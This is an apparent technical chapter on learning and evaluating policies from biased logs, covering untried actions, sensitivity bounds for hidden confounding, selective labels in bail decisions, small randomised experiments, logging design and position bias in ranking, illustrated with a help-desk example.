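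Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, work out how bad this can get. They measure a policy's exposure by the share $D$ of its choices that fall on untried actions:

$$D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid x)=0} \pi(a \mid x)\Bigr].$$

For results between 0 and 1, they prove that training can pick a policy that falls short of the best candidate by as much as the largest $D$ among the candidates. In the proof, every tried action fails and every untried one succeeds, so all the estimates are zero and don't distinguish the policy that works from the others. In another of their examples, results range from −1 to 0, and a good policy averages −0.1 while a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy takes untried actions 60% of the time and each results in −1, weighting leaves out a loss of 0.6, and both policies are estimated at −0.1. Capping the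 weights or collecting more data doesn't help, because the error is bias rather than noise.

One of three remedies is to forbid untried actions by setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. This removes the bias, but the new policy can never choose an untried action, even if similar actions did well on similar inputs. The developer also has to run the old policy on every new input to find out which actions it would never have taken. If the old policy no longer exists, the developer must rely on a fitted approximation of it.

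Another remedy is to fill in the missing results. A cautious developer assumes the worst possible result for every untried action, and a more optimistic one uses an outcome model's prediction. Doubly robust estimates already use such predictions, because their outcome model covers all actions while the correction from residuals covers only the tried ones. Any error in the predictions for untried actions therefore enters the estimate uncorrected.

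The remaining option is to consider only policies whose $D$ is below some limit. Sachdeva and colleagues show that a developer can measure $D$ without running the old policy. The expected importance weight is 1 under overlap and $1 - D$ otherwise, because untried actions never appear in the log.

For "always short" on the altered help-desk log, only the 400 short replies to easy questions count, each with a weight of 1.25. The average weight across the log is 500/1,000 = 0.5, so the policy would take an untried action half the time. To enforce the limit during training, the developer adds a constant to every result and tries several values for it. Changing the constant changes the value that weighting implicitly gives to untried actions.

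Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten categories, and on a dataset of credit-card transactions. They trained old policies and removed their least likely actions to vary the share of untried actions. Forbidding untried actions did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best one. Doubly robust training and limiting $D$ did well on both datasets. When the researchers gave the outcome model fewer input features, doubly robust training did much worse, but limiting $D$ was unaffected because it uses no outcome model. On CIFAR10, the accuracy achieved by limiting $D$ fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of untried actions rose from 43% to 81%.

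They recommend limiting $D$, and the results support doing so when the log includes choice probabilities, as it did in these tests. If the probabilities are estimated instead, an average weight below 1 could also mean that the estimates are wrong.

### Bounds without assumptions

Hidden information is a problem even for actions the old policy tried often. Without the "easy" and "hard" labels, the original help-desk log shows only 500 short replies with 350 successes and 500 long replies with 250 successes.

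For "always long", 250 of the 1,000 customers certainly had their problem solved by a long reply. Nobody knows how the 500 customers who got short replies would have fared with long ones. If all of them would have failed, the success rate is 25%, and if all would have succeeded, it is 75%. By the same reasoning, "always short" succeeds between 35% and 85% of the time. For results between 0 and 1, the bounds on always taking action $a$ are

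$$P(a)\,\bar r(a) \;\le\; V \;\le\; P(a)\,\bar r(a) + 1 - P(a),$$

where $P(a)$ is the share of records with that action and $\bar r(a)$ is their average result. The width is the share of records with other actions, so a longer log from the same policy doesn't narrow it.

The bounds contain the true rates of 65% and 55%, but they are so wide that long replies could be anywhere from 60 points worse than short ones to 40 points better. With two actions, the range for the difference is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so these bounds alone can never show which action is better. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, call a training method based on such bounds highly conservative. The method ignores the log's information about how the old policy chose actions.

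### Limiting the influence of hidden information

Narrower bounds need an assumption about how strongly hidden information influenced the old policy. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Kallus and Zhou take from earlier work in statistics, states it in terms of odds. The odds of an action with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. Let $\mu(a \mid x)$ be the probability given the logged input, which the analyst can estimate, and $\mu(a \mid x,u)$ the probability given the hidden information $u$ as well. The model assumes that $u$ changes the odds by at most a factor $G$:

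$$\frac{1}{G} \;\le\; \frac{\mu(a \mid x,u)}{1-\mu(a \mid x,u)} \Bigg/ \frac{\mu(a \mid x)}{1-\mu(a \mid x)} \;\le\; G .$$

If $G = 1$, hidden information had no influence. If $G$ is unlimited, the previous bounds return.

This puts limits on the importance weights. Let $w = 1/\mu(a \mid x)$ be the weight the analyst would use for a policy that always takes action $a$, and let $W = 1/\mu(a \mid x,u)$ be the correct one. Since $W - 1 = (1-\mu)/\mu$ is one divided by the odds,

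$$1 + \frac{w-1}{G} \;\le\; W \;\le\; 1 + G\,(w-1).$$

Half the replies in the help-desk log are long, so $w = 2$. With $G = 4$, the correct weight of any record is between 1.25 and 5. These limits are the weights for easy and hard questions in the original example, where the question type moved the odds from even to either 4 to 1 or 1 to 4.

The limits on the weights alone allow success rates above 100%. If every successful long reply had a weight of 5, the success rate of "always long" would be 250 × 5/1,000 = 125%. But the 500 long replies have to represent all 1,000 questions, so their weights must add up to 1,000. The success rate is highest when the 250 failures have the lowest weight, 1.25. Their weights then total 312.5, which leaves 687.5 for the successes, or 2.75 each. This is within the limit and gives a success rate of 69%. The rate is lowest, at 31%, when the 250 successes have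 a weight of 1.25 instead. The same calculation for "always short" gives a range of 44% to 81%.

| Limit on hidden influence | Always long | Always short |
|---|---|---|
| $G = 1$ | 50% | 70% |
| $G = 5/3$ | 40% to 60% | 60% to 76% |
| $G = 4$ | 31% to 69% | 44% to 81% |
| None | 25% to 75% | 35% to 85% |

The raw figures favour short replies, but that ranking is certain only while $G$ is below 5/3, where the two ranges meet. Suppose that any reply would solve 600 of the questions and no reply would solve the other 400. If the old model gave long replies to 250 of the solvable questions and 250 of the unsolvable ones, the log would show the same 250 successes among the long replies and 350 among the short. Yet length would make no difference, and both policies would succeed 60% of the time. The odds of a long reply to an unsolvable question would be 250 to 150, or 5/3.

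### Arguing for a value of G

We can't determine $G$ from the log, because the same 1,000 records fit very different values. If the old model's choice of reply length didn't depend on the question, $G$ is 1 and long replies really are 20 points worse. The records also fit the story of solvable and unsolvable questions, where $G = 5/3$ and long and short replies are equally good, and the original example, where $G = 4$ and long replies are ten points better. As Kallus and Zhou note, the uncertainty about the weights does not shrink as the log grows.

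So the value of $G$ has to be justified in some other way. If the old policy was software whose complete input is in the log, nothing hidden could have influenced its choices and $G$ is 1. This argument rarely works for human decision-makers, who know things that nobody writes down. For those cases, Kallus and Zhou point to a method that uses recorded variables for comparison. The analyst leaves out a variable such as age or gender, measures how much this changes the odds, and asks whether an unrecorded variable could plausibly matter as much.

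An analyst who chooses $G$ by comparison with a recorded variable can set it too low. Suppose the help-desk log recorded whether each customer had a paid plan, and the old model gave short replies to 60% of paying customers and 40% of the others. Knowing the plan would change the odds of a short reply by a factor of 1.5. An analyst who assumed that nothing hidden mattered more than the plan would set $G$ to 1.5 and conclude from the pooled figures that short replies were better. That conclusion would be wrong, because the hidden question type changed the odds by a factor of 4.

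Reporting the tipping point, meaning how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn the conclusion, is safer. For example, a report could say, "Short replies are better unless something unrecorded changed the odds of a short reply by a factor of 5/3 or more." People who knew the old system can dispute that claim. Here, anyone who remembered that the system treated hard questions differently would see that a factor of 5/3 is not much.

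### Training a policy under the bounds

Kallus and Zhou train policies by comparing them with a baseline, usually current practice. For each candidate, their method finds the weights allowed by a chosen $G$ that make the candidate look worst against the baseline. It then picks the candidate with the best worst case. The baseline scores zero against itself, so the method picks another policy only if it beats the baseline under every allowed set of weights.

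If the help desk always sent long replies, a company that ignored hidden information would switch to short ones and lose ten points. With $G = 4$, this method would keep the long replies. But it would also keep short replies if those were current practice, even though long ones are better. The method guarantees only that the new policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This guarantee requires that the true $G$ is no larger than the chosen one, and that every action had some chance of being taken whatever the hidden information was.

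Kallus and Zhou tested the method on a well-known case of misleading data. An observational study in the Women's Health Initiative suggested that hormone replacement therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In a parallel randomised trial, the disease became more common among women on the therapy, and the organisers stopped that arm early. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on the records of 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, minus an invented bonus of 0.5 to 1.5 for receiving treatment, which stood in for the therapy's other benefits. Methods that assumed no hidden information learned policies that did worse than treating nobody. The robust method avoided this harm and, for a variety of bonuses, did better than treating nobody. Because the bonus was invented, the result is evidence about the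 training method but not about whom to treat.

Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, object that Kallus and Zhou's bounds are wider than the assumptions require and that the nested search is unstable. The help desk shows how the extra width can arise. Kallus and Zhou divide by the total of the weights, whatever it is, instead of requiring the correct total. With $G = 4$, the highest rate for "always long" becomes

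$$\frac{250 \times 5}{250 \times 5 + 250 \times 1.25} = 80\%,$$

and the lowest becomes 20%. That range is wider than the 25% to 75% that needed no assumption at all. After the division, a failed reply has an effective weight of 0.8, which would mean that the old model chose it with a probability of 1.25.

Hess and colleagues instead derive a formula for the tightest bound on each action for each input. The bound for a whole policy is then an average,

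$$V^{\pm}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,Q^{\pm}(a,x)\Bigr],$$

where $Q^{+}$ and $Q^{-}$ are the highest and lowest expected results that $G$ allows. A developer can optimise this directly, without an inner search over weights. They also construct an estimator of the bound with the lowest possible variance in large samples, and report better results than earlier methods on synthetic and real data.

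Even better bounds do not determine which action to choose when they overlap. With $G = 4$, long replies are between 50 percentage points worse and 25 points better than short ones. A developer who wants the highest guaranteed success rate, which is the main goal of Hess and colleagues' method, would choose "always short", because its success rate is at least 44%, compared with at least 31% for "always long". A developer who compares policies with current practice would keep current practice.

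Another option is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from the better of the two policies. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that the best policy by this standard chooses at random whenever it is uncertain which of the two is better. If the help desk gives long replies with probability $q$, its regret is at most $25(1-q)$ points if long replies are better and $50q$ if short ones are. These limits are equal at $q = 1/3$, where the regret is at most about 17 points, whereas it could reach 25 under "always short" and 50 under "always long". On the true figures, the mixture would succeed 58% of the time. Choosing at random also remedies the underlying problem of hidden information, because it produces new records with known probabilities.

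### Results seen only for accepted cases

Many old policies decided whether to accept a case, and the log has results only for the cases they accepted. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gave this situation its name. The situation combines both gaps above, because judges may never release some kinds of defendant and may see things in the courtroom that nobody records.

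Differences between judges can partly make up for this. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 randomly assigned cases, so their defendants are alike on average. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 180 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 120 fail to appear. From the strict judge's cases alone, the failure rate if everyone were released could be from 12% to 42%, because the outcomes for the 300 people not released are missing. The lenient judge's cases narrow that range to between 18% and 28%.

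*The Selective Labels Problem* uses the same differences to compare a predictive model with human judges, through a method called *contraction*. The analyst takes the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, ranks them by the risk the model predicts, and removes the riskiest 200. This leaves 700 releases, as many as the strict judge made, all with known outcomes. If 90 of the 200 people removed had failed to appear, 90 failures remain, compared with the strict judge's 120. The analyst doesn't have to guess what a detained person would have done, or know what the judges saw. The paper applies the method to data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

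But contraction evaluates the model only as an addition to the lenient judge. The 100 people whom that judge detained stay detained in the calculation. Used alone, the model might have released them all, and in the worst case all would have failed to appear, for a total of up to 190 failures. The result is therefore most reliable when the lenient judge releases nearly everyone. Contraction also can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge did.

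Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied machine learning to bail decisions in New York City, using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In one simulation, an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk could cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. But the simulated policy releases people whom judges detained, so these figures depend on predictions of outcomes that nobody observed.

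Such predictions are hard to defend. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that judges probably act on unrecorded information, so an outcome model fitted to released defendants may be badly biased for those who were not released. It adds a hidden variable that affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour, much as the bounds with $G$ do. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method for filling in the missing outcomes depends on unverifiable assumptions.

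Analysts who compare judges often assume that a strict judge detains everyone a lenient judge would, plus some others. *multi margin selection in leniency designs* objects that judges also differ in what they pay attention to. One may respond mainly to the seriousness of the charge and another to previous convictions, so two judges with the same release rate may release quite different people. Stevenson (2016) found evidence of such differences among the eight bail magistrates who handled 331,615 criminal cases in Philadelphia. The magistrate strictest on shoplifting was 30 percentage points more likely to detain a person accused of it than the magistrate most lenient on it. Stevenson's analysis therefore lets each magistrate's strictness vary with the offence, the defendant's record and other characteristics.

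This objection undermines conclusions about which additional people strict judges detain, but not the basic contraction comparison, which needs only random assignment and matching release rates. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and replaces it with a formal analysis that treats the assigned judge as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the result.

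There is also disagreement about which harms to count. A policy that minimises missed hearings at a fixed release rate ignores the harm that detention does. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an alternative that weighs the harms of detention and bail as well as those of missed hearings and new crimes.

Comparing judges doesn't help with defendants whom every judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some of these defendants may be legally ineligible for bail, so the standard corrections do not apply to them. It proposes treating consistent rejection as evidence of a bad result and filling in the missing labels accordingly. That may be reasonable if the experts are independently right, but if they share a prejudice, the new policy will inherit it.

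The same difficulty is more severe in intensive care. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect a comatose patient not to recover, nobody can find out whether they were right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) notes that weighting and imputation cannot supply the true outcome for such patients. The doctors' predictions, which a model would be meant to support, therefore help determine which patients' recovery can be observed.

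## Adding a small randomised sample

The bounds on the help desk's two policies overlap because the log doesn't show how the old model chose between short and long replies. The company can resolve this by tossing a coin to choose the length of each new reply for a while. Hidden information then can't influence the choice, both lengths can occur on every kind of question, and every choice probability is 0.5.

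The number of replies this takes depends on the size of the difference. Companies commonly plan a test to have 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of replies per arm (the group of customers who get one length) is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2475+0.2275)}{0.1^2} \approx 372 ,$$

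where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% and the 80%.

The company needs about 370 replies of each length. With that many, it would typically find that long replies do ten percentage points better, give or take seven. The old log without question labels was consistent with anything from 60 points worse to 40 points better. If the company also records whether each new question is easy or hard, about 275 replies of each length are enough, because it can then compare long and short replies to questions of the same difficulty. Detecting a five-point difference, 55% against 60%, would take about 1,530 replies of each length.

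If the help desk currently sends everyone long replies, sending short ones to 370 customers for the test would leave about 37 more of them without a solution.

### What the old log can still add

The company may want to average in its 1,000 old records. In those records, long replies did 20 points worse than short ones, but in the randomised sample they would do about ten points better. That 30-point difference is more than six standard errors, so the company should conclude that the estimate from the old records is biased and ignore it.

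A disagreement of three points would be harder to judge, since it could come from bias or chance. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (2021) shows that in such cases a suitable method can use the log to make the estimate more accurate on average, even if nobody knows how large the bias is. It also shows that, in general, no method can use the log to give a shorter confidence interval that is still valid. The interval has to allow for any bias too small for the experiment to detect, and in a small experiment that bias can be large.

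The log is more useful for finding out how the effect varies between inputs. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, first fit the apparent effect $\hat\omega(x)$ to the log, then use the experiment to fit a simple correction:

$$\hat\tau(x) = \hat\omega(x) + \hat\theta^{\top}x .$$

The correction can extend to inputs the experiment left out. Suppose the company randomised only weekday questions and found that the log understated the benefit of long replies by 30 points. If long replies look five points worse in the log at weekends, the corrected estimate is that they are 25 points better. That estimate is right only if the bias is the same at weekends, which a weekday experiment can't confirm. Still, assuming that the bias has a simple form is weaker than the usual assumption that there is none.

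### When users choose their own model

Users' choices of language model can bias a usage log. Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and rates its summaries highly. Experiments that override these choices disrupt people's work, so companies usually keep them small.

The method makes better use of a small experiment by separately considering what a model would have written and how good that reply would have been. It uses three sources of data. The log contains many inputs, replies and ratings from users who chose their own model. The experiment contains far fewer, from users who were randomly assigned one. The simulator reruns any candidate model on stored inputs, which produces new replies but no ratings.

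Let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average rating of reply $m$ to input $x$ in the experiment. The value of model $a$ on that input is then

$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \text{sim}(x,a)}\bigl[r^*(x,m)\bigr].$$

The developer runs the model on each input, scores its replies with the rule learned from the experiment, and averages the scores. The mean of these averages over all inputs is the model's overall value.

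The scoring rule has to come from the experiment because ratings in the log can be biased even for a fixed text. Suppose half of all users like brevity and would rate a terse summary 0.9, while the others would rate it 0.5. The summary averages 0.7 in the experiment. If 80% of the people who choose the terse model like brevity, the same summary averages 0.82 in the log.

The formula holds under these conditions:

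- Chance alone decides which model each user in the experiment gets.
- The simulator writes what the model would have written in real use, and the experiment includes replies of the same kind.
- The same user would rate the same reply the same way in the log, in the experiment and in later use.
- The model affects the rating only through its reply. Users who rate a reply by the brand name above it violate this.
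- Users' unrecorded traits affect the reply only through the stored input and the choice of model.
- The experiment's inputs come from the population the developer cares about.

The log does not appear in the formula, so a developer with unlimited randomised ratings would not need it. But with only 100 ratings of texts that are nearly all different, the scoring rule has to be a regression that generalises across texts, and the log may help to fit it.

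### Six ways to fit the scoring rule

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods for choosing which of 20 summarisation systems to use for each news article. *Regret* is the gap between the recommended system's score and the score of the best system for that article. The last column shows how much each method's regret exceeded the best method's, averaged over 48 settings.

| Method | Use of the log | Use of the experiment | Average rank | Excess regret |
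|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Fits the rule jointly, with weight $\lambda$ | Fits the rule jointly and sets $\lambda$ | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Log only | Fits the rule | None | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | None | Fits the rule | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounding | Fits a first version | Fits a correction | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| Pooled residuals | Fits a first version and part of the correction | Fits part of the correction and sets $\lambda$ | 4.40 | 24.0% |
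| Learned features | Reduces the text to a few features | Fits the rule to those features | 5.62 | 77.6% |

Grounding adapts the method of Kallus, Puli and Shalit. Pooling, which comes from *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (2025), fits a model by minimising $(1-\lambda)$ times the average squared error on the experiment plus $\lambda$ times the average squared error on the log. It uses the $\lambda$ whose model best predicts held-out parts of the experiment.

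The log helped most when the experiment was tiny. With 2,000 log records and 20 randomised ratings, pooling the two had a regret of 0.0128, against 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 ratings, the experiment alone was slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. These gaps are not much larger than the noise. With 20 ratings, the experiment-only method had a regret of 0.0170 in the runs with a small log and 0.0140 in those with a large one, a difference that must be noise because the method ignores the log.

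Using the log did more harm when Jin and Syrgkanis changed the ratings so that only summaries above a high threshold satisfied users. Average regret was 0.0376 for the experiment alone, 0.0423 for pooling and 0.0477 for the log alone. In a separate test with an invented scoring rule and 100 randomised ratings, a method that used the log performed best at all six strengths of hidden influence when the log had 2,000 records. With 20,000 records, the experiment alone performed best at five of the six. The experiment had not changed, so the methods that had done best with the smaller log must have got worse with ten times as much biased data, although the differences were small.

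The coding benchmark used real software issues and one candidate patch from each coding agent. The score combined whether the patch fixed the issue with how small and focused it was. Learned features beat both pooling and the log alone by about 0.004 when fixing the issue had no weight in the score, but lost by about 0.042 when it had full weight. The features came from statistics about the patches, which are a poor guide to whether a patch works. Most of the other differences between the leading methods were too small to matter.

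A developer who also wants each model's average score can add a doubly robust correction from the experiment. For summarisation, this reduced the error of the log-only estimates from 0.048 to 0.031 with 800 ratings. But it raised the error of the experiment-only estimates from 0.11 to 0.25 with 100 ratings. With 20 systems, 100 ratings provide only five per system, and each residual has a weight of 20.

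The replies in both benchmarks were real, but Jin and Syrgkanis simulated the users and their choices. The log-only method came second for summarisation, which suggests the simulated bias was mild. On the help desk, the same method would recommend the wrong reply length. The rankings are therefore weak evidence of how the methods would perform on real logs. Jin and Syrgkanis advise developers to confirm any choice with a live randomised test.

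### Conversations with several turns

The method covers only single replies. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first reply and on unrecorded traits such as patience. If the developer treats the whole conversation as the output, those traits affect the output directly, which breaks the condition on unrecorded traits. If the developer instead replays a new model on the stored transcript, it answers messages that people wrote in response to the old model, because the simulator can't produce the messages they would have written to the new one.

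A single reply can break the condition too, if the model draws on memories about the user that the log leaves out.

A developer can still randomly assign a model to each whole conversation and compare the average results. This needs no simulator, but each rating counts towards only one model, so the experiment has to be larger.

### Choosing what to randomise

An even split is a natural choice for two reply lengths. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) prove in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that choosing uniformly among all the actions also gives the best worst-case protection when the developer knows neither the target policy nor the success rates.

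With many actions, this protection requires a lot of data. Suppose the target policy will choose evenly among the ten best of 10,000 items. Under uniform choice, only about one record in 1,000 involves any of those ten. In a simulation of this case, 100,000 uniform records gave an estimate only as accurate as 1,000 records from a policy that chose among the ten items with the highest predicted success. Uniform choice would also mostly show users things they don't want. A milder option for search engines is to swap results between ranks.

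A developer who knows the target policy but nothing about success rates should simply run the target policy. If the success rates $v(x,a)$ are known too, the best logging policy for plain importance weighting is

$$\mu_{\text{new}}(a \mid x) \propto \pi(a \mid x)\sqrt{v(x,a)} .$$

For example, if two items succeed 90% and 10% of the time, and the target policy picks the worse one 90% of the time, the formula picks it only 75% of the time. Compared with running the target policy, this lowers the variance of the estimate by about a quarter and raises the success rate during the test from 18% to 30%. This works because a failure contributes zero to the estimate whatever its weight, so the noise comes from the successes.

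That advantage depends on the estimator. If the company scored success as 0 and failure as −1, the same reasoning would favour the item that fails more. A doubly robust estimate using the target policy's own records and an accurate outcome model would have even lower variance. Douglas and colleagues leave such estimators to future work.

For several candidate policies, they replace $\pi(a \mid x)$ with the square root of its average square across the candidates. If the success rates are only predictions, the developer should shrink each one towards the average for that input:

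$$\tilde v = (1-w)\,\hat v + w\,\bar v, \qquad w = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon^2+\sigma^2},$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the prediction errors and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true success rates between actions. These predictions can come from the old log, even a biased one. Since the developer knows the new probabilities exactly, a poor prediction makes the estimate less precise but not biased, as long as every action the target policy uses keeps some chance.

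A simpler design is to choose uniformly at random among the $k$ actions with the highest predictions. Douglas and colleagues simulated a target policy that used 200 of 100,000 items. With 1,000 records, the best $k$ was 181, and its squared error was about one-fiftieth that of the best softmax policy, which gives every item some probability. But this design never chooses actions outside the top $k$, which leaves a bias that more records can't remove. With 100,000 records, the best $k$ rose to 249. Spreading the choices over more actions is safer if the target policy is still undecided.

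### Filling the gaps in an existing log

A company that trusts its old log can concentrate the new sample where the log has few records. In *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, Tucker and Joachims (2022) treat the old and new records as the output of one mixed policy and choose the new sample's action probabilities to minimise the variance of the combined estimate.

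The help desk's log has 100 short and 400 long replies to hard questions. Ignore the difference in their success rates, and suppose the target policy would send equal numbers of each. If the company can collect 500 more replies, 80% should be short, which makes the combined total even. If it can collect only 100, all of them should be short. The design always gives some probability to actions that the old policy never tried. In tests on Yahoo news recommendations with 900 old and 100 new records, over a wide range of conditions, it gave much more precise estimates than collecting the new records uniformly or with the target policy.

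The calculation needs the old policy's probabilities. If hidden information influenced the old choices and nobody stored those probabilities, mixing in the old records brings the bias back, so the company should analyse the new sample separately.

Untried actions are a simpler case. If the old model always gave hard questions a long reply, the company already knows from the log that 40% of those 500 replies succeeded. About 265 short replies to hard questions would be enough to detect a ten-point difference, and the company would not need to randomise replies to easy questions. It should still randomise some long replies to hard questions, in case customers or products have changed since the log was recorded.

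*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that automates this kind of exploration. For each new input, it picks the action with the highest plausible result. It tries that action live only if the log has too little data on it, and otherwise relies on a prediction. In a simulation with 20 actions, 12 of them already well understood, a refined version needed about 20% as many live trials as a method that ignored the log.

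However, the researchers gave the algorithm nearly exact predictions for those 12 actions instead of fitting them to a log. On three real classification datasets, the algorithm had to learn the predictions. There, the basic version did about as well as ignoring the log, and the refined version, which also reuses successful logged choices, did best. Both versions assume that hidden information did not bias the log.

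### What to store from now on

Recording choice probabilities adds little work, because a language model already computes them to sample, and some training software already keeps them. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a method for training language models on problems with checkable answers, using replies that may come from several older versions of the model. The method stores each token's probability under the version that wrote it and uses that probability to weight the token. In the paper's tests, this worked better than using no weights or weighting whole replies.

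| What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The full input, including system prompt, conversation history, retrieved documents and stored memories | Rerunning other models on the same input; ruling out hidden information |
| Model version and time | Separating versions and periods |
| Temperature, truncation and other sampling settings | Recomputing probabilities; finding actions that could never occur |
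| The probability of the action, as actually used | The denominator of the importance weight |
| The rejected alternatives and their probabilities | Checking overlap; reconstructing how the system chose |
| Filters and human overrides, with whatever they removed or replaced | Correcting for missing or altered records |
| Whether chance assigned the message, the conversation or the user | Calculating the right margin of error |

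The stored probability should be the probability that the whole system makes the choice, which can differ greatly from the model's own. Suppose a help desk uses a model to draft four replies to each hard question and sends a short one if any is short. Each draft is short with probability 0.2, but the customer receives a short reply with probability $1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$. An analyst using only the model's probability would give each short reply a weight of 5 instead of 1.7.

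## Search and recommendation logs from an old ranking system

Like the help-desk model, an old ranking system determines which items get results in its log. It also determines where on the page each item appears, and people click more on items near the top even when those items are no better, an effect called *position bias*. Uber found it on the home feed of its food-delivery app, where stores with the same expected relevance got more orders near the top than lower down. The bias can reinforce itself, because a model trained on those orders will rate the top stores as relevant and put them at the top again.

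Since random rankings give users worse pages, companies prefer to estimate the bias from the clicks they already have. To do that, they need a model of how rank and relevance combine to produce a click.

### The two-part click model

A classic click model assumes that users click on a result if they look at its position and find it attractive. The probability of a click is then the product of two probabilities. Many companies use a variant that adds two effects on the log-odds instead:

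$$\log\frac{P(\text{click})}{1-P(\text{click})} = \theta_k + \gamma_{q,d} ,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the effect of rank $k$ and $\gamma_{q,d}$ is the relevance of document $d$ to query $q$. Researchers call this a two-tower model, because one neural network computes the rank effect and another computes relevance from features such as how many words the query and document share. The developer trains both networks together on the old clicks, then discards the rank network and orders new results by relevance alone.

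Clicks depend only on the sum of the relevance and rank effects, so the log may not separate them. Suppose it shows document A only at rank 1, where users click it 50% of the time, and document B only at rank 2, where they click it 20% of the time. The log-odds of a click are 0 and −1.39. The documents could be equally relevant if moving from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers the log-odds by 1.39, or rank could have no effect and A could be more relevant by 1.39. Any split of the 1.39 between rank and relevance fits equally well, and so does a rank effect of −2, which would make B the more relevant document. More clicks on A at rank 1 and B at rank 2 can't distinguish these explanations.

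Suppose the log also shows A at rank 2, where users click it 27% of the time. The log-odds there are −0.99. The document is the same, so the whole change must come from rank, which makes the rank effect about −1.0 and leaves a relevance gap of about 0.39. The model predicts that users would click B about 40% of the time if it appeared at rank 1.

That prediction depends on the form of the model. Under the classic product model, moving A down multiplies its click rate by 0.27/0.5 = 0.54, so B would have a click rate of 0.2/0.54, or 37%, at rank 1. The three click rates fit both models perfectly.

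### Which logs can separate rank from relevance

Clicks can determine relevance even if not every document appears at every rank. The ranks can be drawn as points in a graph, with a line between two ranks whenever some document appears at both for the same query. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Identifiability Matters* that, for the product model, clicks determine relevance up to a common scale if and only if this graph is connected. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) show in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that a connected graph is also enough for the log-odds model, up to a constant added to every document's relevance. Neither the scale nor the constant affects the order of the results.

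For example, suppose the old ranker sometimes swapped the documents at ranks 1 and 2, and sometimes those at ranks 3 and 4, but never moved a document from one pair to the other. We could add 1 to the effects of ranks 3 and 4 and subtract 1 from the relevance of every document shown there, and all the click probabilities would stay the same. Showing even one document sometimes at rank 2 and sometimes at rank 3 would remove this ambiguity.

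Chen and colleagues use the graph to find the smallest set of extra swaps that connects it. They choose swaps that need few displays, since a swap tells the developer little if hardly anyone clicks. For a document with relevance $r$ and two ranks that users look at with probabilities $e_1$ and $e_2$, the number of displays needed is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{r e_1} + \frac{1}{r e_2} - 2 .$$

With $r = 0.5$, this is 4 for ranks that users look at 100% and 50% of the time, and 22 for ranks they look at 50% and 10% of the time. If the developer can't collect new data, they can assume that two ranks have the same effect and merge them, but this introduces some error if the effects differ.

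Chen and colleagues report finding a disconnected graph in TianGong-ST, a real search log. The problem gets worse as developers account for more details of the display. With five ranks, three types of content and two types of device, there are 30 combinations to connect instead of five.

Most click models return a single value for each effect, so a developer can't see that other values would fit equally well. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) instead train a model that returns a probability distribution for each rank's effect and each document's relevance. This is a useful aim, but the distributions are hard to interpret. The paper shows that the model's training objective is highest when every distribution shrinks to a single point, even if many points fit equally well, so the spread depends partly on a correction that discourages shrinking.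 The distributions are also independent of each other, so in the example of A and B they could not represent the one relationship that can be learned from the log, that a stronger rank effect means a smaller relevance gap.

### Similar documents instead of swaps

A ranker that always returns the same list for the same query never swaps documents between ranks. But the relevance network computes relevance from a document's features rather than its identity, and similar features can occur at different ranks for different queries. For example, a page that matches its query moderately well may come first for an obscure query and tenth for a popular one.

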